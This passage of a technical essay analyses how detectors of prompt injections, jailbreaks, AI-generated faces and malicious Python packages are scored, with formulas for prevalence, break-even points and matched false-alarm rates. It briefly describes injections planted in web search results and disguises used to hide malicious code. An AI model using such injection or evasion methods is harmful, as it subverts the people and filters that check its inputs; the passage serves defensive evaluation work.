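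Those refusals may not all be errors. StruQ is designed to make a model follow the original instruction and ignore later ones, and a second question closely resembles a later instruction. Ignoring the second question is a mistake if the user wrote both, but it is what the developer wanted if a question with the same wording came from a web page.

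## How the share of attacks in the test changes the verdict

The number of extra false alarms in a test depends on how many benign inputs the test contains. In the worked example, which had equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, adversarial training raised both accuracy and F1. When 1% of the inputs are attacks, the same training lowers both scores, although neither detector has changed.

### Accuracy, precision and F1 at any prevalence

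Let T be the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the prevalence, which is the share of inputs that the detector should flag. As shares of the whole test, the four counts are:

- True positives: pT
- False negatives: p(1 − T)
- False positives: (1 − p)F
- True negatives: (1 − p)(1 − F)

Putting these into the definitions gives:

- Accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F)
- Precision = pT / [pT + (1 − p)F]
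- F1 = 2pT / [p + pT + (1 − p)F]

T depends only on the inputs the detector should flag, and F only on the benign ones, so adding more inputs of the same kinds changes neither rate. Accuracy, precision and F1 also depend on p, the share of attacks in the test.

The table below uses 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are attacks. At that share, the original 2,000 inputs would include only 20 attacks, and the false-alarm counts would not be whole numbers. The detection rates are still 60% and 90%, and the false-alarm rates are still 2% and 8%.

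| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 60 | 90 |
| FN | 40 | 10 |
| FP | 198 | 792 |
| TN | 9,702 | 9,108 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| Precision | 23.3% | 10.2% |
| F1 | 0.335 | 0.183 |

On the even test, training removed 300 misses and added 60 false alarms. Here it removes 30 misses and adds 594 false alarms. The next table shows the scores before and after training for tests with other shares of attacks.

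| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% → 92.0% | 2.9% → 1.1% | 0.056 → 0.022 |
| 1% | 97.6% → 92.0% | 23.3% → 10.2% | 0.335 → 0.183 |
| 5% | 96.1% → 91.9% | 61.2% → 37.2% | 0.606 → 0.526 |
| 10% | 94.2% → 91.8% | 76.9% → 55.6% | 0.674 → 0.687 |
| 20% | 90.4% → 91.6% | 88.2% → 73.8% | 0.714 → 0.811 |
| 50% | 79.0% → 91.0% | 96.8% → 91.8% | 0.741 → 0.909 |

Accuracy is a weighted average of T, the share of attacks detected, and 1 − F, the share of benign inputs classified correctly. For the trained detector these are 90% and 92%, so its accuracy hardly changes with the share of attacks in the test. The untrained detector gets 98% of benign inputs right but only 60% of attacks, so its accuracy depends heavily on that share.

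A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − p, or 99% when attacks make up 1% of the test, which is higher than either real detector's. A detector exceeds this accuracy only if pT is greater than (1 − p)F, which means its precision is above 50%. The trained detector doesn't reach that precision until attacks make up about 8% of the test.

F1 has the opposite weakness, because it rewards flagging everything when most of the test is attacks. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of attacks. That is only 0.02 when p is 1% but 0.947 when p is 90%. The trained detector scores 0.943 at 90%, which is lower than the detector that flags everything.

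### Break-even points

Suppose training changes the two rates from T and F to T′ and F′, and write ΔT and ΔF for the increases, both positive. Accuracy then changes by pΔT − (1 − p)ΔF, so it improves when

p / (1 − p) > ΔF / ΔT

The left side is the number of attacks per benign input. In the worked example the right side is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, so accuracy improves if the test has more than one attack for every five benign inputs, which is a prevalence above 1/6 (16.7%).

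For F1, the trained detector is better when

T′ [p + pT + (1 − p)F] > T [p + pT′ + (1 − p)F′]

The terms in pTT′ cancel, which leaves pΔT > (1 − p)(TF′ − T′F). Since TF′ − T′F equals TΔF − FΔT, the condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > T × ΔF/ΔT − F

In the example, the right side is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.1, so F1 improves if the test has more than one attack for every ten benign inputs. This means attacks must make up more than 9.1% of the test.

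Precision is easiest to handle as odds, the number of correct alarms per false one:

Precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [T / F]

A change in prevalence multiplies both detectors' odds by the same factor, so it can't change which has the higher precision. Precision improves only if T/F rises, so detections have to grow by a larger proportion than false alarms. In the example, detections grew by half while false alarms quadrupled, and T/F fell from 30 to 11.25. Training therefore lowers precision at every prevalence between 0 and 1.

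| Score | Improves when | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p/(1 − p) > ΔF/ΔT | Above 16.7% |
| F1 | p/(1 − p) > T × ΔF/ΔT − F | Above 9.1% |
| Precision | T′/F′ > T/F, at any prevalence | Never |

T is at most 1 and F is at least 0, so the break-even prevalence for F1 can't be higher than the one for accuracy. Between the two points, training raises F1 but lowers accuracy. At 12% prevalence, for instance, F1 rises from 0.687 to 0.724 while accuracy falls from 93.4% to 91.8%. If training raises T/F, F1 improves at every prevalence, though accuracy can still fall when attacks are rare enough.

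When attacks are very rare, F1 is roughly twice the precision, so the detector with the higher T/F gets the higher F1. When nearly every input is an attack, F1 approaches 2T/(1 + T), so the detector with the higher detection rate gets the higher F1, regardless of false alarms.

*PIDS-Bench* tested ProtectAI, an off-the-shelf prompt-injection detector, at its default threshold of 0.5 and at 0.002, the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set. On the test split, which has 2,070 injections and 1,848 benign prompts, the lower threshold raised the detection rate from 85.8% to 91.3% and F1 from 0.904 to 0.929. Those scores imply about 114 more injections caught and 26 more false alarms, which raises the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 6.0%. By the formulas above, the lower threshold gives better accuracy only when more than about 20% of prompts are injections, and better F1 only above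 about 15%. Below about 15%, the default threshold does better on accuracy, precision and F1.

The threshold of 0.002 was chosen by maximising F1 on a validation set that was 51% injections, so it depends on that share. Lowering the threshold helps only when attacks make up more than a certain share of the data. A threshold tuned on an even mixture will therefore tend to be too low for traffic in which attacks are rare.

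Some break-even points are close to the share of attacks the testers chose. When attacks made up half the test, the two-vote rule for Rajaratnam and colleagues' voting detector had a slightly higher F1 than the three-vote rule. If attacks had made up less than roughly 43%, the three-vote rule would have had the higher F1.

T, the rise in detection rate, also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose a content filter catches 95% of undisguised harmful messages with or without adversarial training, and training raises its detection rate on disguised ones from 60% to 90%. If attackers disguise one harmful message in ten, the overall detection rate rises by only 3 points, from 91.5% to 94.5%. With the same 6-point rise in false alarms, training then improves accuracy only if harmful messages make up more than two thirds of the traffic. If every harmful message in the test were disguised,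 the detection rate would rise by 30 points and the break-even share would be 16.7%.

### Tests that contain only one class

Many robustness tests consist entirely of attacks. Prevalence is then 1, and the formulas reduce to:

- Accuracy = T
- Precision = 1, provided the detector flags anything at all
- F1 = 2T / (1 + T)

Perfect precision on a test that contains only attacks is uninformative, because there was nothing to flag wrongly. F1 on that test depends only on the detection rate but looks better. A detector that catches half the attacks has an F1 of 0.667.

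An attack-only test also favours detectors that flag too much. In *PIDS-Bench*, DeBERTa-PI caught 97.0% of 405 injections disguised with number-for-letter substitutions, lookalike characters or invisible characters, and ProtectAI caught 90.6%. On a separate set of 1,472 benign prompts that resemble attacks, DeBERTa-PI raised false alarms on 80.4% and ProtectAI on 21.6%. On the benchmark's ordinary test split, which has both attacks and benign prompts, DeBERTa-PI still has the higher detection rate, but ProtectAI has the higher F1, 0.904 against 0.804.

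When a test contains only benign inputs, prevalence is 0 and accuracy equals 1 − F, where F is the false-alarm rate. F1 is useless here because its numerator is zero when there are no attacks to catch. A detector that flags one benign input in a thousand gets the same F1 of 0 as one that flags all of them. If the detector raises no false alarms, F1 is 0/0, and software that prints 0 for this gives the worst possible score to a detector that made no errors on the test. The false-alarm rate is the right metric for a benign-only test, and *PIDS-Bench* reports it.

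Results from one-class tests become informative when combined. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to tell AI-generated faces from photographs and tested them separately on five datasets, three of photographs and two of generated faces. Because each dataset holds a single class, they report accuracy but not precision or recall. Accuracy is therefore the detection rate on generated faces and one minus the false-alarm rate on photographs.

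One of their detectors, a ResNet trained on one dataset of each kind, was tested on two datasets that were new to it: SDFace, which contains generated faces, and CelebA, which contains photographs. On unaltered images, adversarial training raised the detection rate on SDFace from 86.9% to 99.4%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on CelebA from 5.7% to 98.4%. On an even mixture of the two datasets, accuracy would fall from 90.6% to 50.5%. Adversarial training would improve accuracy only if generated faces made up more than 88% of the images.

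Sun and colleagues cite this detector's accuracy on attacked SDFace images, which rose from 0% to 64.5%, as evidence that adversarial training helps on unfamiliar data. But the same detector labelled more than 99% of the attacked CelebA photographs as fake. It came close to labelling most unfamiliar faces as fake, which looks like robustness when the dataset contains only generated faces. Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. When the researchers used a different pair of training datasets, it reduced the detection rate on one unfamiliar set of generated faces from 100% to 1.5%.

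### When attacks are rare

Security researchers encountered the same problem decades ago in intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in records of computer activity. When people judge what an alarm means, they tend to ignore how rare the event is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture material, 1% of connections are attacks, and the system classifies both attacks and valid connections correctly 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 connections, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the share of attacks, because it is equally accurate on both classes. Its precision is 90% on a test with equal numbers of attacks and valid connections, but 8.3% on this traffic.

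Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detection systems more than the detection rate does. By the odds formula, raising the detection rate T from 60% to 100% multiplies the number of correct alarms per false one by only 1.67, while cutting the false-alarm rate F from 1% to 0.001% multiplies it by 1,000. When the share of attacks p is tiny, only an improvement as large as the second can make most alarms correct.

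Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) list Axelsson's assumptions: a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions a day, ten records per intrusion and one security officer to handle the alarms. Two intrusions produce 20 records in a million, a prevalence of 0.002%. Even if the system flags all 20, at least half of its alarms will be false unless it flags fewer than about one in 50,000 benign records.

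The detectors from the worked example would be unusable in this setting. Each day, the detector would flag 12 of the 20 intrusion records and about 20,000 benign ones before training, and 18 intrusion records and about 80,000 benign ones after training. In the journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warns that the required false-alarm rate may in some cases be unattainable.

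*PIDS-Bench* makes the same calculation for two prompt-injection detectors that its researchers trained, DeBERTa-v3-FT and DistilBERT. Their F1 scores are 0.988 and 0.983 on the benchmark's test split, where 53% of prompts are injections. The table gives their precision at the same thresholds when injections are rarer.

| Benign prompts : injections | DeBERTa-v3-FT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
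| 99 : 1 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 : 1 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

All six precisions come from putting each detector's T/F into the odds formula. T/F is about 75 for DeBERTa-v3-FT and 39 for DistilBERT. With 999 benign inputs per injection, DeBERTa-v3-FT raises about 13 false alarms for every injection it catches, and DistilBERT about 25. The two differ by half a point of F1 on the even test, but DistilBERT raises nearly twice as many false alarms per catch. At that 999 to 1 ratio, DeBERTa-v3-FT's F1 would be about 0.13.

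It's less clear which row describes real traffic. The paper calls 999 to 1 "realistic" in its main text and "very rare" in an appendix, and the right ratio surely differs between a public chatbot that attracts attackers and an internal tool that summarises invoices. The calculation also assumes that benign prompts in use resemble those in the test split. DeBERTa-v3-FT's false-alarm rate was 31% on security-related prompts from public collections, compared with 1.2% on ordinary test prompts, so an application that handles many security-related prompts would have much lower precision than the table gives.

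### Scores that merge clean and robust accuracy

Combining an image classifier's clean accuracy, C, and robust accuracy, R, into a single number requires a similar choice of mixture. Yun and colleagues make the choice explicit by defining overall accuracy as (1 − q)C + qR, where q is the share of attacked images in the test. The plain average of C and R is this formula with q at one half. It is the accuracy on a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and is as arbitrary as that mixture.

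ReBAT, a training method from Wang, Li and colleagues' *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), is a good test case. It addresses robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. This typically begins after the trainer reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model. The researchers argue that smaller updates let the model memorise the attacks on its training images. One of their remedies is to strengthen the training attack once the learning rate drops, but they warn that this lowers clean accuracy.

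*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares ReBAT with and without the stronger training attack on CIFAR-10. The table gives its results and those from the original ReBAT paper for the same network design. Both papers measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Source and training attack | Clean | Robust | Average | Harmonic mean | Robust ÷ clean |
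|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu, usual | 82.09 | 50.72 | 66.4 | 62.7 | 0.618 |
| Wang and Liu, stronger | 77.57 | 50.91 | 64.2 | 61.5 | 0.656 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, usual | 81.86 | 51.13 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 0.625 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, stronger | 78.71 | 51.49 | 65.1 | 62.3 | 0.654 |

In Wang and Liu's runs, training with the stronger attack lowered clean accuracy by 4.52 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.19 points. The average and harmonic mean of the two fell, but the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose. By the mixture formula, overall accuracy improves only if q, the share of images that are attacked, is greater than 4.52/(4.52 + 0.19), or about 96%.

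That break-even point is about 90% using the original paper's figures. The estimate changes so much because the gain in robust accuracy is tiny. In both papers, the gain is smaller than the 0.41-point difference between their robust accuracies for ordinary ReBAT, so it may be partly noise. Either way, the loss of clean accuracy is much larger than the gain.

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, 2CR/(C + R), also implies a mixture of clean and attacked images. Wang and Liu call it the "Natural-Robustness Ratio", though it isn't a ratio of the two accuracies. A small gain in robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean (C/R)² times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy. When C is 82.09 and R is 50.72, that factor is about 2.6, so the harmonic mean ranks models with accuracies close to these as if roughly 72% of images were attacked.

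Choosing the average or the harmonic mean can change how published methods rank. On a larger network, Wang and Liu list ReBAT at 85.25% clean and 54.78% robust accuracy. They list KD+SWA, which trains on softened labels and averages the model's parameters over time, at 87.45% and 53.59%. KD+SWA has the higher average, 70.5 against 70.0, but ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean, 66.7 against 66.5. The two methods break even when the share of attacks, q, is 65%, which lies between the 50% implied by the average and the 70% or so implied by the harmonic mean. A reader who knows roughly how often attacks will occur can choose between the methods directly from their clean and robust accuracy.

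The ratio R/C is the worst of the three for comparing models, because it can rise when a model loses clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of clean images and 10% of attacked ones, so its ratio is a perfect 1.

Sun and colleagues use this ratio as their "robustness score", and their results show the problem. When the ResNet began calling nearly every CelebA photograph fake, its accuracy fell from 94.35% to 1.58% on clean photographs and rose from 0% to 0.55% on attacked ones, so its robustness score rose from 0.00 to 0.35. Another detector, which first measures how closely an image-generating model can reconstruct each picture, scored 0.39 on the same dataset, with 72.05% clean and 28.00% attacked accuracy. The two scores are nearly the same, although the second detector labels 45 times as many clean photographs correctly. In the same table,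 a detector scored 1.58 on selfies because it was right on 40.5% of attacked ones but only 25.6% of clean ones.

The ratio measures only how much of a model's clean accuracy is left under attack. To interpret it, a reader also needs the model's clean accuracy and, ideally, the clean accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design, which Bunzel had to look up for *VanillaBench*. A detector's clean accuracy and robust accuracy each combine misses and false alarms, so merging the two mixes four error rates with weights that the reader can't see.

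### What to report instead

The basic results are the detection rate T and the false alarm rate F, each given with the number of inputs it was measured on. Accuracy, precision and F1 can all be calculated from T, F and the share of attacks in the test, but none of these scores is enough on its own to recover T and F.

Balanced test sets are still useful because they measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate efficiently. A realistic sample of 10,000 inputs with 1% attacks would contain only 100 attacks, so a measured detection rate of 90% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With 1,000 attacks, the margin would be about 2 points. But the accuracy, precision and F1 from a balanced test are unreliable forecasts for traffic with a different share of attacks.

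Precision needs a stated range of prevalence, such as the three rows in the table from *PIDS-Bench*. Developers rarely know the true figure, and it can change from day to day, so a range is more honest than a single guess. It's also useful to turn the formula round and ask what false-alarm rate a target precision P requires:

F = T × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − P) / P]

For a detector with a 90% detection rate, the largest acceptable false-alarm rates are:

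| Prevalence | For half of alarms to be correct | For nine in ten to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The adversarially trained detector in the worked example, with its 8% false-alarm rate, meets only the requirement in the top left cell.

Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes many benign inputs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign inputs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Even with no false alarms on the 1,848 benign prompts in the test split of *PIDS-Bench*, that limit would be about 0.16%, which isn't low enough for the bottom row of the table. Confirming a rate of at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign inputs with no false alarms.

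When attacks are rare, uncertainty in the false-alarm rate F carries over almost fully into precision. For DeBERTa-v3-FT at a threshold of 0.5, the paper reports an F of 1.24%, with a 95% interval from 0.70% to 1.62%. At 999 benign prompts per injection, precision would be about 12% at the low end of that interval and 6% at the high end. A precision range should therefore reflect the uncertainty in F as well as the range of plausible attack shares.

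If a paper gives only its precision P and the make-up of its test set, a reader can still recover the ratio that matters:

T / F = [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Here p is the prevalence in the paper's test. Multiplying T/F by the odds of an attack in the reader's own traffic gives the number of correct alarms per false one. For example, a precision of 95% on a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs means a T/F of 19. If the reader's traffic has one attack per 100 benign inputs, the detector raises about one correct alarm for every five false ones. This conversion adjusts only for the proportions of the two classes, so it's accurate only if the reader's attacks and benign inputs are the same kinds as those in the test.

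## Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

In the worked example, adversarial training raised the detection rate from 60% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 8%. Lowering the old detector's threshold so that it flagged more inputs could have had the same effect, so these changes don't show that the trained detector is better at telling attacks from benign inputs.

Suppose a tester lowers that threshold until the old detector also flags 8% of benign inputs, and it then catches 88% of attacks. At that false-alarm rate, training added 2 points of detection. The other 28 points of the 30-point gain came from accepting four times as many false alarms, which required no training.

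The 88% is an assumption. The old detector's 60% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate give only one point on its ROC curve, which isn't enough to calculate the real figure but does set a minimum. Flagging a random 6.1% of the inputs that the old detector passes would raise its false-alarm rate from 2% to 8% and its detection rate from 60% to 62.4%. Training can therefore account for at most 27.6 of the 30 points. If attack scores and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, the old detector would catch about 82% of attacks at an 8% false-alarm rate, and training would have added about 8 points. Measuring the actual gain requires running the old detector at the new false-alarm rate.

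Changing a detector's threshold can raise its detection rate substantially without retraining. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests Aegis-Guard-D, a moderation model, on prompts from specialised domains. The model's average detection rate was 43.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 75.4% at a 5% rate, a gain of 32 points.

### Running the comparison

A fair test allows both detectors the same share of false alarms. The tester sets aside benign inputs that neither detector saw in training and splits them into a calibration set and a test set. For a 1% allowance, each detector scores the calibration set, and its threshold goes at the score that only the top 1% exceed. In general, for an allowance α:

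Threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the detector's scores on the calibration set

The tester then freezes both thresholds and measures false alarms on the benign test set and detections on the attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses this rule with a 1% false-alarm rate and keeps the threshold fixed while the attacks change. A developer who can't foresee new attacks would have to do the same. Each detector needs its own threshold because a score of 0.9 can be rare in one model and common in another.

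Matching the false-alarm rate also removes most of the disagreement between scores. Two detectors with the same false-alarm rate on the same test set differ only in detection rate. Accuracy, precision and F1 all rise with the detection rate, so the detector that catches more attacks scores higher on all three at any prevalence.

You can also match the detection rate and compare false alarms. If the old detector must flag 10% of benign inputs to catch 90% of attacks, training has cut false alarms by a fifth. That reduction may matter more than a 2-point gain in detection suggests.

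A frozen threshold rarely produces exactly the intended false-alarm rate on new inputs. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a detector for web pages crafted to plant instructions in a language model's search results. On the calibration data, the detector's threshold led it to quarantine 0.498% of clean results, just under the 0.5% limit, and catch 80.4% of the crafted pages. The paper warns that these results guarantee nothing about new data.

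Small calibration sets make the problem worse. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) aims for a 2% false-alarm rate using 100 clean images, so each threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring images. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, although the paper claims the procedure ensures a rate of at most 2%.

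The calibration data can also differ in kind from the data the detector will be used on. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated prompts. With these thresholds, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model it monitored.

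With a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, MTK's actual rate on real prompts for the model Llama-2 was 23.6%, and it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types. When the researchers reset the threshold using real prompts, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57.0%. Nearly 40 points of the original detection rate had therefore come from the looser threshold. Testers should report the false-alarm rate they measured as well as the one they aimed for.

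### Why the area under the curve can mislead

The AUC looks like a way to avoid choosing a threshold. If T(F) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate F, then

AUC = ∫ T(F) dF, for F from 0 to 1

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the detection rate averaged over every possible false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC, so a detector could lose all its detections in that range and its AUC would barely change.

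Suppose detector A catches no attacks until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, and catches all of them above that rate. Detector B catches 60% of attacks with no false alarms, and its detection rate then rises linearly to 100% as its false-alarm rate rises to 100%. A has an AUC of 0.95 and B only 0.80. B is still the better choice for anyone who can tolerate at most 1% false alarms, because A would catch nothing at that rate.

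Tehabsim and colleagues found that a real detector, MTK, behaves much like A. One type of jailbreak in their test adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. MTK's AUC for this attack on Llama-2 was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a 5.4% false-alarm rate and all of them at 7.6%. The false-alarm rates come from 500 benign prompts, so the two results are only 11 flagged prompts apart (27 against 38). Each rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so two detectors that are both "at 5%" could differ this much through luck in setting the threshold.

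It's safer to look at the ROC curves on both sides of the target false-alarm rate. A logarithmic axis for that rate, from perhaps 0.01% to 10%, makes the low rates easier to read. On a linear axis, rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width. The curves may also cross, in which case neither detector is better overall.

Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-alarm rate. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta compared two versions of its own prompt-injection filter. PromptGuard 2 had a slightly lower AUC than PromptGuard 1 on English text, 0.980 against 0.987. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks and PromptGuard 1 caught 21.2%.

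Some papers report a partial area, which averages only over low false-alarm rates. For rates below 10%, *PIDS-Bench* reports a partial area of 0.937 for DistilBERT and 0.850 for DeBERTa-v3-FT, although DistilBERT ranks injections less well over the rest of the curve. A partial area is an improvement on the full area, but a 10% limit still includes rates that are too high for a developer who needs 0.1%.

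*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also finds that models with reasonable overall separation can do badly at strict false-alarm rates, and suggests that the main cause is calibration rather than poor ranking. Calibration can explain a bad result at a default threshold but not at a matched false-alarm rate, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change their order, and so leaves the ROC curve the same. If a detector catches few attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, most attacks score below the top 1% of benign inputs, and the detector can catch more at that rate only if it ranks the inputs differently.

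### PromptShield and PromptGuard

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared prompt-injection detectors at four matched false-alarm rates. They trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, on 20,000 examples, about half of them injections. They tested it and several earlier detectors on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, in which the attacks were worded differently.

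Their main result is that PromptShield caught 65.3% of injections at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors at that rate, caught 9.4%. (This is Meta's first version.) They also ran PromptGuard at three thresholds:

| PromptGuard threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.91% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.80% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.03% |

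PromptGuard scores so many benign prompts close to 1 that its threshold has to be 0.99988 to bring false alarms down to about 1%. Even at its default threshold, with nearly three times as many false alarms, it catches less than a quarter of the injections. PromptShield catches 94.8% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the choice of threshold can't explain its advantage on this test.

The cause of that advantage is harder to determine, because the main version of PromptShield is a much larger model. The table below includes InjecGuard, another earlier detector, and a smaller version of PromptShield built on DeBERTa.

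| Detector | Parameters | AUC | Detected at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

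At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the small PromptShield beats PromptGuard by 22 points despite having fewer parameters. The large PromptShield, which is more than 40 times the size of the small one, scores another 34 points higher. Some of the 22-point lead may arise because PromptShield's training and test attacks follow the same four basic strategies. The small model scores zero at a 0.05% false-alarm rate because no usable threshold came close enough to that rate.

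Whether PromptGuard or InjecGuard catches more attacks depends on the false-alarm rate, so a claim that one is better should state the rate. PromptGuard has the higher AUC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.5%. PromptGuard leads at 0.1%, and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05%.

The exact percentages should also be read with some caution. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, and they say they should have used the validation data. They also accepted any threshold whose false-alarm rate was within 25% of the target. If half of the 24,000 test examples were benign, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be about 12 prompts, and the detection rate at that point would depend on a handful of them. These problems could not explain a gap of 56 points, but they could affect the closer comparisons in the table.

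Another experiment in the same paper shows how unmatched false-alarm rates can exaggerate a gain. The researchers trained a second version of the large detector without any chatbot conversations. At the strictest threshold for each, the second version caught 70.9% of injections on the full test with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, while the original caught 53.7% with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. At a slightly looser threshold, the original caught 65.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, and by mixing thresholds it could reach at least 67% at 0.17%. The gain is therefore at most about 4 points at the same false-alarm rate, compared with 17 points at the strictest thresholds.

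Matching false-alarm rates makes detectors comparable only within a single test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PromptGuard 1 caught 12.8% of injections in Jacob and colleagues' test and 21.2% of attacks in Meta's later test, while its developers had originally reported 71%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors at the same 1% rate. On AgentDojo, a test built from the outputs of an AI agent's tools, the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of injections and PromptGuard 1 caught 9.5%. On BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, tables and code, PromptGuard 1 caught more, 36.0% against 10.4%. Liu chose each threshold on the same benign inputs used for the test, and notes that this favours the detectors.

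### Malicious Python packages in the laboratory

Unlike the PromptShield comparisons, a study of malicious software, *One Detector Fits All*, isolates the effect of adversarial training. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector for PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. It uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and classifies packages using features such as calls to sensitive functions and traces of encoded text.

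The researchers used a program to disguise malicious packages without changing the harm they did. The program encoded web addresses and commands, split strings, renamed functions, added useless code and rewrote calls in unusual but equivalent ways. It searched for the combination of changes that most reduced the detector's score. For adversarial training, the researchers added disguised packages to the training set, labelled as malicious.

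They first tested the detector on MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. These are the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| | Undisguised malicious packages | Disguised malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| After adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

This is strong evidence that the detector improved. The false-alarm rate is the same in both rows, so flagging more readily can't explain a gain of 62 points. The researchers also disguised the test packages anew to evade the trained detector, which makes the test harder than reusing disguises aimed at the old one.

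The attack used the same kinds of disguise in training and testing. The benign test packages were also all in their original form, so this test doesn't show whether the detector recognises hidden malicious code or mostly reacts to the disguise.

### The same detector on live releases

Montaruli and colleagues then ran the detectors on packages uploaded to PyPI between October 2 and December 21, 2024. The results cover 122,396 releases, 354 of them malicious. The labels came from two public databases of malicious packages and from the researchers' checks of everything the detectors flagged, so a malicious package that the databases and detectors all missed would count as benign.

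They trained ten versions with different shares of the disguised packages. The table shows results for the original detector and six of those versions, all at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate.

| Share of disguised packages added | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 1,210 | 68.4% | 16.7% | 0.268 | 98.92% |
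| 10% | 223 | 1,219 | 63.0% | 15.5% | 0.248 | 98.90% |
| 20% | 246 | 1,210 | 69.5% | 16.9% | 0.272 | 98.92% |
| 50% | 237 | 1,218 | 66.9% | 16.3% | 0.262 | 98.91% |
| 70% | 239 | 1,216 | 67.5% | 16.4% | 0.264 | 98.91% |
| 90% | 220 | 1,217 | 62.1% | 15.3% | 0.246 | 98.90% |
| 100% | 146 | 1,219 | 41.2% | 10.7% | 0.170 | 98.83% |

The detection rate improved from 24.3% to 86.8% in the laboratory, but the number of real malicious packages detected rose only from 242 to 246. One reason is that real attackers seldom use disguises as thorough as those in the laboratory. Of the 254 malicious packages that at least one of the two detectors found, only 66 showed any of the disguises in the study, and only 31 combined more than one.

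Training on all the disguised packages cut the detection rate from 68.4% to 41.2%. Accuracy barely changes, because 96 more missed packages are a tiny share of 122,396 releases. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.71% accurate, higher than any version in the table. Precision and F1 do fall clearly, because detections drop while the number of false alarms stays almost constant.

The order in which the researchers added packages may explain the sudden fall between 90% and 100%. They started with the disguised packages that still received the highest scores, so the last tenth were presumably those that looked most benign to the detector. Learning to flag those probably raised the scores of many benign packages, so the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 1%.

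### How much four packages can prove

Montaruli and colleagues chose the 20% setting because it did best on the same live releases. It was the only one of the ten settings that beat the original detector. The other nine found fewer packages, and the counts rise and fall without a clear trend as the share increases. If retraining randomly changes the count by several packages, the best of ten versions could easily finish four packages ahead of the original even if adversarial training did nothing useful.

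The paper's totals also show which packages each detector found:

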